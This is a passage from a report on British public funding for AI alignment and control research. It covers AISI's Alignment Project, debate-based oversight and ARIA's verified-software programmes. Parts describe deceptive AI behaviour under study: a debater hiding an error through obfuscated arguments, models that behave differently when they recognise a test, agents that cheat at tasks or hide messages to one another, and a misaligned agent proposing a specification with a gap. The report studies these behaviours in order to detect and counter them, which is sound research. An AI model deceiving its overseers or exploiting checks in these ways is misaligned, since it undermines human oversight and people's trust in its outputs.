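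The systemic scheme left those last three questions mostly to AISI's own staff and the AI companies. Even so, it defined safety broadly, to include work, privacy and the law. Its 20 grants included projects on AI risk training for trade union members, wearable devices that film bystanders, and AI agents in judicial decision-making. Several of these projects would have fitted the research councils' programmes on responsible AI. The Challenge Fund was closer to the narrow meaning of AI safety, since alignment and control were two of its four priorities.

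### Did "Security" change what AISI funded?

AISI changed its name on 14 February 2025. If it kept to its timetable, it had chosen the 20 systemic projects a month earlier, so they aren't evidence of how the name change affected its grants. The only remaining evidence is the wording of the two calls.

Some subjects did become less prominent. When the government announced the systemic grants in October 2024, it cited deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks, and AISI invited research on changes in the labour market. In March 2025 the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* mentioned neither deepfakes nor misinformation, and it referred to jobs only as something AI would create. It referred instead to national security, misuse and the institute's "renewed security focus". A researcher studying how automation affects council staff could reasonably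 have thought that AISI had lost interest, even though the fund accepted proposals outside its priority areas.

Other parts of the message stayed the same. Ministers presented both schemes as a way to build public trust in AI, so that businesses would adopt it faster and the economy would grow. Both also covered failures in finance, healthcare and energy.

AISI took "Safety" out of its name and then, oddly, offered its first grants for alignment and control, which many researchers would call the core of AI safety. At the launch, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, still described alignment and human oversight as "key open questions in technical AI safety", and the call for applications referred to "safe and secure" AI throughout.

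The different purposes of the two schemes probably explain more of this change than AISI's new name does. AISI had designed the systemic grants to cover what its model testing left out, whereas the Challenge Fund was for outside help with its own research priorities. Those priorities would have included alignment and control under either name. The change is easier to see in the ministers' announcement than in the rules for applicants. Only the missing list of awards could show whether it extended to spending, because the fund was open to alignment research but may still have spent most of its money on misuse.

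## The Alignment Project, July 2025 to 2026

On 30 July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund three times as large as the Challenge Fund, which it closed two days later. The Alignment Project funds only research on alignment and control, so it fits the narrow definition of AI safety better than any other British public scheme. It is also the most international of these schemes, because companies, foundations and the Canadian and Australian governments help to fund it, and researchers in any country could apply.

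### From £15 million to £27 million

The government announced "over £15 million" for the Alignment Project at its launch. According to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private funders for companies with commercial ideas.

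In February 2026 six more partners joined and contributed another £12 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, almost half of this and about a fifth of the new £27 million total.

Few of the other partners have said what they gave. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, put the Canadian contribution at up to C$1 million, only for research in Canada. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic, like AWS, was providing computing resources. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* described the Safe AI Fund as a venture capital firm, so the fund's contribution is probably investment.

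| Partner | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research organisation CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, value unknown |
| Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Probably investment, sum unknown |
| AISI, UKRI, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures | July 2025 | Sums unknown |
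| OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | Sums unknown |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant; any money of its own unknown |

The known contributions total about £11 million, including the AWS credits. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes those credits. If it does, about £16 million came from partners that have not published a figure, including the British government. Credits are worth less to most researchers than the same amount of cash because they cannot be used to pay salaries.

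In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as "now available", with a second round of grants still to come. But by August the AI Security Institute was saying that the first round had awarded all of it, to "over 60 projects".

"Available" was accurate in February, when £27 million was the total the partners had promised. AISI's later claim to have awarded that sum is plausible, because it works out at an average of £450,000 across 60 projects, well inside AISI's range of £50,000 to £1 million, and OpenAI intended its money for the first round. But AISI's announcement gave no grant sizes, so the best description is that the partners committed £27 million and AISI reports having awarded it. Much of the money is still unspent, because AISI pays monthly in arrears and some projects last two years.

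### Grants for universities, shares for companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had excluded companies from the Challenge Fund but let them apply to the Alignment Project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that universities and non-profit organisations would normally receive grants, while companies might receive investment in return for a stake in the business. British subsidy rules could also exclude a company that had already received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years.

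The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation receiving the money. Most doctoral students therefore couldn't lead a project, though they could work on one. AISI said it would usually find a host for independent researchers, which made the fund more open to them than the research councils are.

AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. Several people at an information session in August 2025 pointed out that a university might need most of that time just to hire someone. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable, and it did not hold everyone to the shorter timescale. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, received two years of funding from DSIT.

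Researchers own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free licence that it can pass on to others. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and on which funder was paying.

### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed 500 words for the problem and how to solve it, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Proposals had to be relevant, feasible, original and of practical use, and the team had to be able to deliver them.

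AISI's Research Sponsors judged this first stage. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, so the sponsors would have to assess about 160 proposals per working day.

Shortlisted teams then had about four weeks to write a full application with a sponsor's help. AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed these applications to avoid "advocacy bias". A selection board made the final decisions. AISI planned to give applicants the results in November and announced the winners in February 2026.

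| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Over 800 | | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | Under 13% | Under 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | Under 7.5% |

The applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About seven in eight failed at the first stage, based on roughly 1,200 words and without individual feedback, while most of those who reached the second stage succeeded. The sponsors' initial review therefore decided far more applications than the independent panel did. This gave AISI's own researchers considerable influence over what the fund supported, even though they had no vote in the final decision.

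The overall success rate was close to that of the systemic safety grants, which funded just under 7% of applicants. OpenAI's own earlier programme, the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants, accepted fewer than 2%, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). Low success rates indicate high demand, but not how many good projects went unfunded. The 41 proposals that AISI shortlisted and then turned down are a better guide to that, since its own experts had thought them worth several weeks of work.

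### A research agenda arranged by discipline

The fund's agenda begins with two broad questions, one about control and one about alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divided these into questions for specialists in different subjects, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most experimental, according to its *Our priority research areas*. An economist or a cryptographer could go straight to the relevant part without first learning the vocabulary of AI safety. The table shows the kind of problem each discipline might help with, in simplified wording rather than AISI's own.

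| Discipline | A typical problem |
|---|---|
| Computational complexity theory | Can someone with little time check an answer that took an AI an enormous amount of work? |
| Economics and game theory | What rules would make honesty the best strategy for an AI with aims of its own? |
| Learning theory | If a model behaves well on its training examples, when will it behave well elsewhere? |
| Cognitive science | What mistakes do people make when they judge an AI's arguments? |
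| Information theory and cryptography | Could two AI systems hide messages to each other in ordinary text? |
| Experimental machine learning | Can researchers catch a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test? |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, and also accepted policy proposals. But two of the fund's seven expert advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised its search for "provable guarantees" in statements AISI published. Lincoln argued that a solution has to survive "optimization pressure". Training rewards a model for whatever scores well, so if the rules have a gap, the model is likely to find it.

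For much the same reason, ARIA hoped its Safeguarded AI programme could prove that a finished controller would keep a power grid safe. Much of the theory in the Alignment Project's agenda is instead about whether the training process rewards an AI for telling the truth. A proof about training could apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which ARIA's method could not easily handle, but it would give less assurance about how the chatbot behaves on any particular occasion.

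### Debate as a way to judge an AI's work

Many of the agenda's alignment questions concern scalable oversight, especially a method called debate. This partly reflects the backgrounds of AISI's staff. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the fund opened, co-invented debate in 2018. AISI warned readers not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, because the agenda was most detailed where its staff and their collaborators had already worked.

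In a debate, one AI answers a question and another tries to show that the answer is wrong. A person, who may know far less than either AI, decides which one won, and both systems learn from the decision. Researchers hope that a person who could never check the whole answer can still judge the one small point on which the debaters end up disagreeing.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software:

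1. The second AI claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
2. The first AI goes through the function step by step to show that the result is right.
3. The second AI challenges a single step, in which the function uses a library of ready-made code.
4. The first AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The second AI replies that the company is running a different version of the library.

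The judge now only has to find out which version the company is running. That takes a minute, whereas reading all the software might take weeks.

Narrowing an argument like this is very efficient. Suppose an AI has done a calculation with about a million steps. It states the result it had reached halfway through, and its opponent chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, only one step remains for a person to check. If the final answer was wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so an opponent who can see where the mistake is can choose the half containing it in every round.

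### How a debater can hide a mistake

The method fails if the honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't find it. A dishonest debater can cause this by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

Suppose Alice wants the judge to accept a false conclusion. She argues that it follows from 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and she chooses claims so difficult that neither she nor her opponent Bob can tell which one it is. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but the original rules let him attack only one claim, and he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Alice wins 99 debates out of 100, so training teaches her to keep arguing this way.

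An earlier fix required the debaters to write out their whole argument in a form a person could judge. In the software example, they would have to document every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. This prevents the trick but loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

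In the example, Bob can say that each of the 100 claims has a 99% chance of being true. Alice's conclusion needs all of them to be true, and even if the doubts were independent, the chance of that would be only about 37%, so Bob's estimates are a good reason to reject her conclusion. Alice can't show that any of his estimates is wrong, because she doesn't know which claim is false either. Whichever claim she picks will be true 99% of the time, as Bob said, so hiding the mistake no longer helps her.

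### What the repair costs

Bob can use the same tactic against some honest arguments. If Alice's correct argument has 100 essential steps, he can still give each step a 99% probability of being true. Alice gains very little by showing that the probability should be 100%, but together the small doubts are enough to defeat her conclusion.

The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore applies only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probability of each part. An argument that software works because it passed 100 tests is stable if 80 passes would have been convincing enough, but a chain of 100 deductions is unstable if one failed link breaks it. Many correct mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, so the method may reject the kind of argument that people usually trust most.

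Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the failure at least errs on the side of caution. The judge may reject a correct argument because it is unstable, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument with only about as much computing power as Alice. Their defence of the stability rule is also reasonable when the evidence consists of many rough human judgements, since a conclusion that depends on the exact value of each would be suspect anyway.

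These mathematical results are about idealised debaters, and assume that people answer the small questions at the end correctly and that training leads both systems to play the game well. Even if both assumptions hold, the aim is a system that answers almost all questions correctly, and a capable system that failed on only a few very important ones could still do great harm. Other researchers have tested debate using language models as both the debaters and the judge, and found some signs that it makes the judge more accurate on standard question sets.

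The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three co-authors, university researchers at Berkeley and Austin, found and fixed the error. This is a good argument for paying outside mathematicians to work on such schemes, because the reliability of a safety method based on a proof depends on the people who check it.

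*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result about secrecy to debate, showing another limit of the method. A company might want its AI to convince an outside judge that an answer is right without revealing the confidential evidence behind it. Under the paper's assumptions, a debate can't in general keep that evidence from the opponent and the judge, who might be working together.

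### What the first grants are paying for

AISI highlighted three of the 60 projects when it announced the awards. The best known is Scientist AI, a system designed by LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. One part of the system proposes explanations and another checks them. They exchange messages in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so it should assess claims without pursuing goals in the world. The system also records where its information came from, which should help it distinguish fact from opinion.

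The main attraction of the design is that a checker with no goals has no reason to deceive anyone. But readable explanations help only if they reflect how the system reached its answer, and a model can produce a tidy account of its reasoning that has little to do with the calculation behind its answer.

Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are economists who work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to behave in a desired way. In a well-designed auction, for example, bidders may do best by stating what the item is worth to them. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to find similar rules for AI. They are also studying developers' control over what an AI remembers, which has no close parallel among people. For example, an inspector could ask a model the same question twice, with the first conversation erased, and see whether its answer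 changed.

Economists usually assume they know roughly what the players want. Nobody yet has that knowledge about a large AI model, so the rules would have to work for a wide range of possible goals.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, but many sets of numbers can perform equally well, and developers can't predict which one training will produce. Two models that give the same answers in training might then act differently in new situations. Silverstein helped develop a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The project will test the method at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions, though even if it can, someone will still have to recognise which solutions are aligned.

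Recipients have announced some of the other awards themselves. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays for five full-time researchers to study test awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. They plan to measure it, build models that show it clearly, and look for ways to reduce it. The work is immediately useful to AISI, whose own tests are much less informative if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

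Canada's C$1 million supports four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each gets C$165,000 for one year and may get a second year of funding. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the original pledge.

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta leads one of the four, which is on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gave dangerous instructions once in every ten million answers, a test with a million questions would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a service that gave 100 million answers a day would produce around ten dangerous ones. Statisticians already have tools for estimating the risk of rare events, and Jiang wants to apply them to language models.

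Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is investigating whether correcting a model's behaviour after release is a safeguard people can trust. According to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute to which both belong, he will study models that learn to cheat at tasks or drift from their purpose without the user noticing. The other two projects are in Toronto. Zhijing Jin uses game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together, and Yonatan Kahn uses simulated data from particle physics to test theories of how models learn. Because Kahn knows the true pattern in the data, he can check whether the model has found it.

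Results have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is the stage between a model's initial general training and its final tuning, and several groups have been investigating whether lessons about good behaviour at that stage carry over to new situations.

### British money for researchers abroad

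The 60 projects are in eight countries, so applicants in at least 34 other countries received no funding. AISI's announcement links to a full list of awardees but does not include totals for the UK or any other country.

None of the eight projects that AISI, CIFAR and the ELLIS Institute have described in detail is British. Five are in Canada (including LawZero), two in the United States and one in Germany. The sample is small, and it is uneven because Canada announced its own awards separately. But all three projects that AISI chose to represent this British government fund were from North America.

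Of the two governments whose terms are known, Canada joined an international fund but reserved its contribution for Canadians, while Britain's DSIT is paying for five researchers in Tübingen. The British approach does less to build up British universities, but it makes more sense if the aim is to solve the alignment problem. A reliable way to detect test awareness would be just as useful to AISI if it came from Germany, and the ELLIS team will release its work as open source.

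### Company money in a public fund

AISI tests the models of companies that now help pay for its grants. Among the funders, OpenAI and Anthropic develop advanced AI, and Microsoft and Amazon sell computing to its users. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the February announcement to questions about digital sovereignty, or how far a country depends on foreign technology companies.

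A fund supported by AI companies may favour research that helps them sell their products safely over research that might show they should not sell them at all. The agenda's focus on "mitigations" for risky systems fits the first kind of research better. This concern seems more realistic than the idea that £5.6 million would buy a favourable test result, since the money is about a twelfth of AISI's annual budget and goes to outside researchers.

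In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its money doesn't influence the selection process and only allows AISI to fund more projects that have already passed expert review. It also argues that independent researchers should test ideas that don't suit any one company's plans.

AISI's rules gave the funders more power than that. In its guidance, AISI told applicants that each member of the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI's statement could still be true, because the company announced its grant three months after the planned decision date, when the panel had probably finished its work. Anthropic and Amazon had been partners from the beginning, so the rule applied to them as well as to the foundations. There is no public record of whether either company scored any applications.

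A fund's advisers can also influence it. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, was on the Alignment Project's advisory board from the launch, well before OpenAI contributed. Bengio was also an adviser, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. The advisers' job is to guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing the winners, and AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest during selection. Its announcement of LawZero's award did not mention Bengio's role or what AISI had done about it.

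The arrangement still has an advantage over a company's own grant programme. OpenAI ran the Superalignment Fast Grants under its own name, whereas a government body organises the Alignment Project's competition and company staff are at most one group among many with a say. If AI companies are creating the risk, it is also fair that they pay for some of the research on it. AISI could answer most of the remaining doubts by publishing which partner paid for each project and which partners scored it.

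### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government promised that a second round would open that summer. AISI repeated this on the fund's website in March. But by 13 August, according to the website, AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason on the site. The simplest explanation is that the money had run out. If the first round awarded all £27 million, a second would have needed new contributions, and DSIT had planned AISI's budget only to maintain its existing work. Irving, one of the fund's leading figures, had also moved to an organisation called Resolution by July, according to the revised paper on debate, but nothing published connects his departure with the decision.

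AISI does not appear to have announced a replacement. The August notice directed researchers to AISI's general grants page for news. At the end of May, that page listed only the Challenge Fund and the systemic safety grants, both long closed to applications.

The change matters most to the people the fund had tried hardest to attract. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise and resubmit their proposals, and about 740 of them had reason to expect a chance in 2026. An economist or physicist who spent a month preparing a first proposal on alignment can easily return to a subject with regular funding. The winners will face the same problem a little later. The fund recommended a maximum of two years, so most of their grants should end by early 2028.

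## ARIA's change of course, November 2025 to December 2026

AISI gave no reason for dropping the second round of the Alignment Project, but ARIA did explain a cancellation of its own. On 28 November 2025 it published an interview with David Dalrymple, who had designed its Safeguarded AI programme, about why ARIA had called off the programme's largest award, worth £18 million, shortly before applications closed. Over the next year ARIA also cancelled a round of trials on physical systems, appointed a new director, and changed the programme's main subject to protecting software against attackers who use AI.

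### Why ARIA stopped the £18 million award

The winner would have adapted existing AI models to the programme's specialised work. By autumn 2025 Dalrymple thought general models would soon be able to do much of this anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, had shown the same trend.

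Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He had not thought of stopping the competition so late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive then agreed to this during a call. Applications were due on 1 October, so ARIA seems to have made the decision about two months before it published the interview.

ARIA gave a second reason in a new programme thesis in May 2026. It now thought countries and companies were less likely to reach a timely agreement to use very powerful AI only behind Dalrymple's gatekeepers. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a developer who refuses to use one, so ARIA decided to concentrate on making society more resilient.

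ARIA used measurements from METR and the research group Epoch AI to support its first reason, that general models had improved, but it cited no evidence for its second, that hope for an international agreement had been lost. The reasons also justify different decisions, the first to stop paying for specialised models and the second to change the programme's purpose.

### What the cancellation cost applicants

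Up to five teams could share £1 million from ARIA to prepare their bids, but the others had to cover their own costs. ARIA invited latecomers to send a three-page proposal until 17 August 2025. Teams whose proposals ARIA liked got a meeting with the programme's staff and scientific director, but no money, and had about six weeks left to write a full bid.

Teams could reuse some of the technical work from their bids, but their plans for the required non-profit and any promises of outside money for it were of little use without the award. ARIA does not appear to have published how many teams were preparing bids or whether it compensated any of them.

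Stopping at once was still better for the applicants than carrying on. Otherwise they would have finished their bids and waited until the end of the year for the result of a competition that Dalrymple expected nobody to win. But ARIA should have noticed sooner, because Dalrymple based his decision on 12 months of AI progress, and ARIA had still been looking for new applicants in August.

### Fewer physical trials and a new director

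Early in 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase of Applications (then called Technical Area 3, or TA3), in which teams would have shared just over £8 million to build AI products for physical systems. ARIA had wanted this work to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong.

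The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how they operate. It is now testing products with industrial partners. HASH also leads the programme's work on how people and AI can write and review proofs together.

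Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as programme director. She had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began, so her appointment does not by itself explain the new direction. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had a closer connection with that direction. At DARPA, the American defence research agency, she had led HACMS, a programme that used mathematical proofs to protect the software of vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple was already considering cybersecurity before Fisher took over.

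ARIA did not change the contracts of the teams working on theory and software. By August 2026 it listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and the other seven as closed, including "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". The first phase of the theory work was due to end in September 2025, so some of the closures were probably planned.

### AI writes the proof and people review the specification

The May 2026 thesis begins with the problem that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. ARIA cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program on its own, a job that might have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. A company that ran hundreds of such agents could not read everything they wrote.

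ARIA's answer is for the agents to produce a mathematical proof along with the software. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. People write a specification of what the software must and must not do, with help from AI.
2. AI agents write the software and look for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the agents try again.
4. People review the specification and the assumptions behind it, because the checker cannot tell whether they are the right ones.

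Engineers have proved software correct for decades, but very slowly. The verification of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. AI may greatly reduce the labour required. ARIA cites a benchmark of more than 12,000 tasks in which ordinary AI models had to write a program from a specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded in 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But each task came with a finished specification, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI can write specifications, which ARIA wants people to review.

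The thesis renames the programme's first Technical Area (TA1) from Scaffolding to Tooling. TA1 teams are building open-source tools for this process, including a database that would accept a claim only if it came with a valid proof. Thousands of agents could then build on one another's results without having to trust one another. Other tools would show the human reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Applications has become TA2, previously the number of the cancelled Machine Learning area.

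### What a verified firewall would guarantee

In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, a program that decides which messages may pass between two networks. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals along dedicated wires. Many of these connections now use the internet, where an attacker may be able to reach them.

As a simplified example, suppose a water company's control room sends commands to a pumping station 50 kilometres away. Each command carries a digital signature that only someone with the control room's secret key can produce. The company wants a firewall that stops everyone else from operating the pumps, and writes this specification: "No message reaches the pumps without a valid signature."

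An AI could meet that specification with a firewall that blocks every message, so the company needs a second rule that every correctly signed command must get through. Once the checker has accepted a proof of both rules, no unsigned message can get through, even of a kind nobody has thought of, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The proof would still leave some attacks possible.

| What happens | Does the proof protect the pumps? |
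|---|---|
| An attacker sends a malformed message that no tester has tried | Yes |
| An attacker records a signed command and sends it again the next day | Only if the specification also forbids repeated messages |
| The firewall's code is correct, but a fault appears when another program translates it for the chip | Only if the proof covers the translated code |
| A thief steals the control room's key | No |
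| A caller tricks an employee into sending a harmful command | No |

The repeated message is the most instructive case because the recorded command has a valid signature, so the second rule requires the firewall to let it through. The mistake is in the specification, and only someone who reviewed it would be likely to find it. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann accepts more generally that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains hard.

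ARIA also says that proofs address only part of cybersecurity. It estimates that attacks that do not rely on methods such as deceiving people or tampering with suppliers account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. The other attacks cause more than half of the losses, which could continue even if every important program had a perfect proof.

### Teams that build and a team that attacks

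On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million competition for software of this kind. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify security-critical software, and one "red team", at £2 million to £3 million, to attack what they built. No organisation could do both jobs. Applicants sent a proposal of no more than five pages.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets its specification. The red team can watch this work, and then has a week to try to break the component. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees its next target with ARIA. The red team is useful because it can look for problems that the specification doesn't cover, which the checker would miss because it only compares the software with the specification.

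ARIA expected most blue teams to have two to four people and an average of up to £200,000 for computing in each cycle. At most eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so computing could cost £1.6 million, about half of a typical grant. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs. If they take no steps to put the software into use within a year of finishing, ARIA may require them to release it or may give the commercial rights to someone else.

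By mid-October ARIA said it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA did not give the size of the awards in that announcement. Eight awards of £2.5 million each would use the whole £20 million budget and leave nothing for the red team, so either some awards are smaller than planned or the budget has grown.

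The programme's overall budget is also hard to reconcile. ARIA's earlier calls allowed about £24 million for Scaffolding, and the £18 million from the cancelled award would raise this to £42 million. Adding £20 million for cybersecurity and £6.4 million for the first phases of Machine Learning and Applications brings the total to about £68 million. ARIA still puts the programme's budget at £59 million and does not appear to have published a revised breakdown.

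ARIA kept the competition open for more blue teams. It first planned to review new bids about once a month but changed to quarterly batches, with a cut-off on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. In early December ARIA had yet to set the next cut-off and warned that it might make no awards in a given batch. Unless it extends the programme, a team chosen in the next batch will probably have less than the ten months ARIA originally considered the minimum. The same page still carried an old notice that the first winners would be announced "in the coming months", although ARIA had already described the eight projects in October.

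### Scaling Trust

ARIA has a second programme in this area, Scaling Trust, with a budget of £49.8 million. It concerns AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of people who may not trust each other. In February, ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) opened the competition for the programme's first research grants.

Suppose your agent is buying a used van from someone else's agent. You will pay up to £12,000 and the seller will accept £10,000, but you both want to keep those limits secret. ARIA divides the agents' job into four parts. Each agent first turns its owner's vague wishes into a precise policy, such as "never reveal my limit". The agents then negotiate a policy that both can accept. Next they design a secure procedure, perhaps one that shows whether a deal is possible without revealing either limit. Finally, they produce evidence that they followed the procedure.

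Cryptographers already know how to make such comparisons, but an ordinary person buying a van can't hire one. ARIA hopes agents will eventually design the right procedure without regular help from people.

The programme has three tracks. Tooling produces open-source agents and parts for them, Fundamental Research works on the theory, and the Arena is a competition where anyone can test their agents against others.

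| Part of Scaling Trust | Planned funding |
|---|---|
| Arena: design and construction | Up to £10 million over three years |
| Arena: prizes | £8 million at first |
| Tooling: four to six teams | £200,000 to £2 million each |
| Fundamental Research: three research centres | About £2 million to £3 million each |
| Fundamental Research: four to 12 smaller projects | About £100,000 to £300,000 each |

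These plans would total about £43 million even at the top of every range. ARIA intends to run another competition in mid-2027 to help organisations adopt the tools.

One research centre would develop formal definitions of security for AI. ARIA argues that researchers still lack precise definitions of basic ideas such as alignment, so they can observe failures but can't prove that a system is secure. A second would study how agents can verify facts about the physical world, for example that nobody has tampered with a sensor or a biological sample. The third would study how agents can design their own security procedures and prove that they work.

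The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where AI agents run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete their tasks and follow their security policies. Red teams can win prizes by making other agents break those policies. Security scores and attacks matter because an agent that sells very well may also be easy to trick into revealing its owner's bank details. Winners must make their agents open source before collecting their prize money.

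ARIA had looked for one partner to build the Arena but chose three: Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It also moved the Arena's planned opening from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027. By October 2026 ARIA had published a list of funded projects for the programme, and in December it was still accepting applications for the Tooling and Fundamental Research tracks. The open call included the three research centres, so ARIA may not have filled all of them.

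### A corrected mistake or a different programme?

The £18 million award gives the strongest grounds for seeing ARIA's change of course as a quick correction. General models can already write many small programs with proofs. Ammann cites a team that used a general model, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite the widely used compression program zlib. The team then proved that a compressed file always opens as an exact copy of the original. An organisation founded in 2026 to develop such abilities would have competed with AI companies that were developing them anyway. A less flexible funder might still have paid for the organisation because it had promised to.

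These successes involve ordinary software, where the rules are exact. The cancelled award was also for AI that could model and control physical systems, and ARIA offers much less evidence that general models will soon do that well. In its 2025 call, ARIA also wanted the winner to set new standards for how an AI organisation governs and secures itself. A company's model cannot replace that half of the award, and no organisation in the new plan has that job.

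The programme has also changed its subject. Dalrymple wanted to limit what very powerful AI could do, whereas most of the new work protects things that people might use AI to attack. By AISI's definition, this work is largely systemic safety. By August 2026, ARIA had moved Safeguarded AI from the Mathematics for Safe AI research area to the one that contains Scaling Trust.

Cybersecurity is also better funded than gatekeepers were. In October 2026 the government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). ARIA is supposed to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it. On that basis it can still justify funding machine-checked proofs, which remain a specialist method, but not cybersecurity as a whole.

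Better security would limit the harm from a misaligned AI as well as from human attackers, because an AI seeking more power would probably have to break into other computers to get it. Some of the targets that ARIA suggested to applicants are close to control research. One is a system that gives an AI agent access only to the files and tools it needs, in case the agent turns hostile. Another forces everything an AI produces through a series of safety checks before it can have any effect. A proof of the second system would show that no output can avoid the checks, but not that the checks recognise every dangerous output.

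Even so, the new plan relies on other people's progress with alignment. ARIA lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The checker would reject a false proof from a misaligned agent. But agents will also help people write specifications, and a misaligned one could deliberately suggest a rule with a gap, like the water company's rule about signatures.

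ARIA was therefore right to act quickly on the £18 million award, but it then replaced the programme's original aim with a more modest one. It hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which leaves little time to test Dalrymple's original claim that a proof could make it safe for AI to help run a power grid.

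## How British funding differs from Open Philanthropy's pattern

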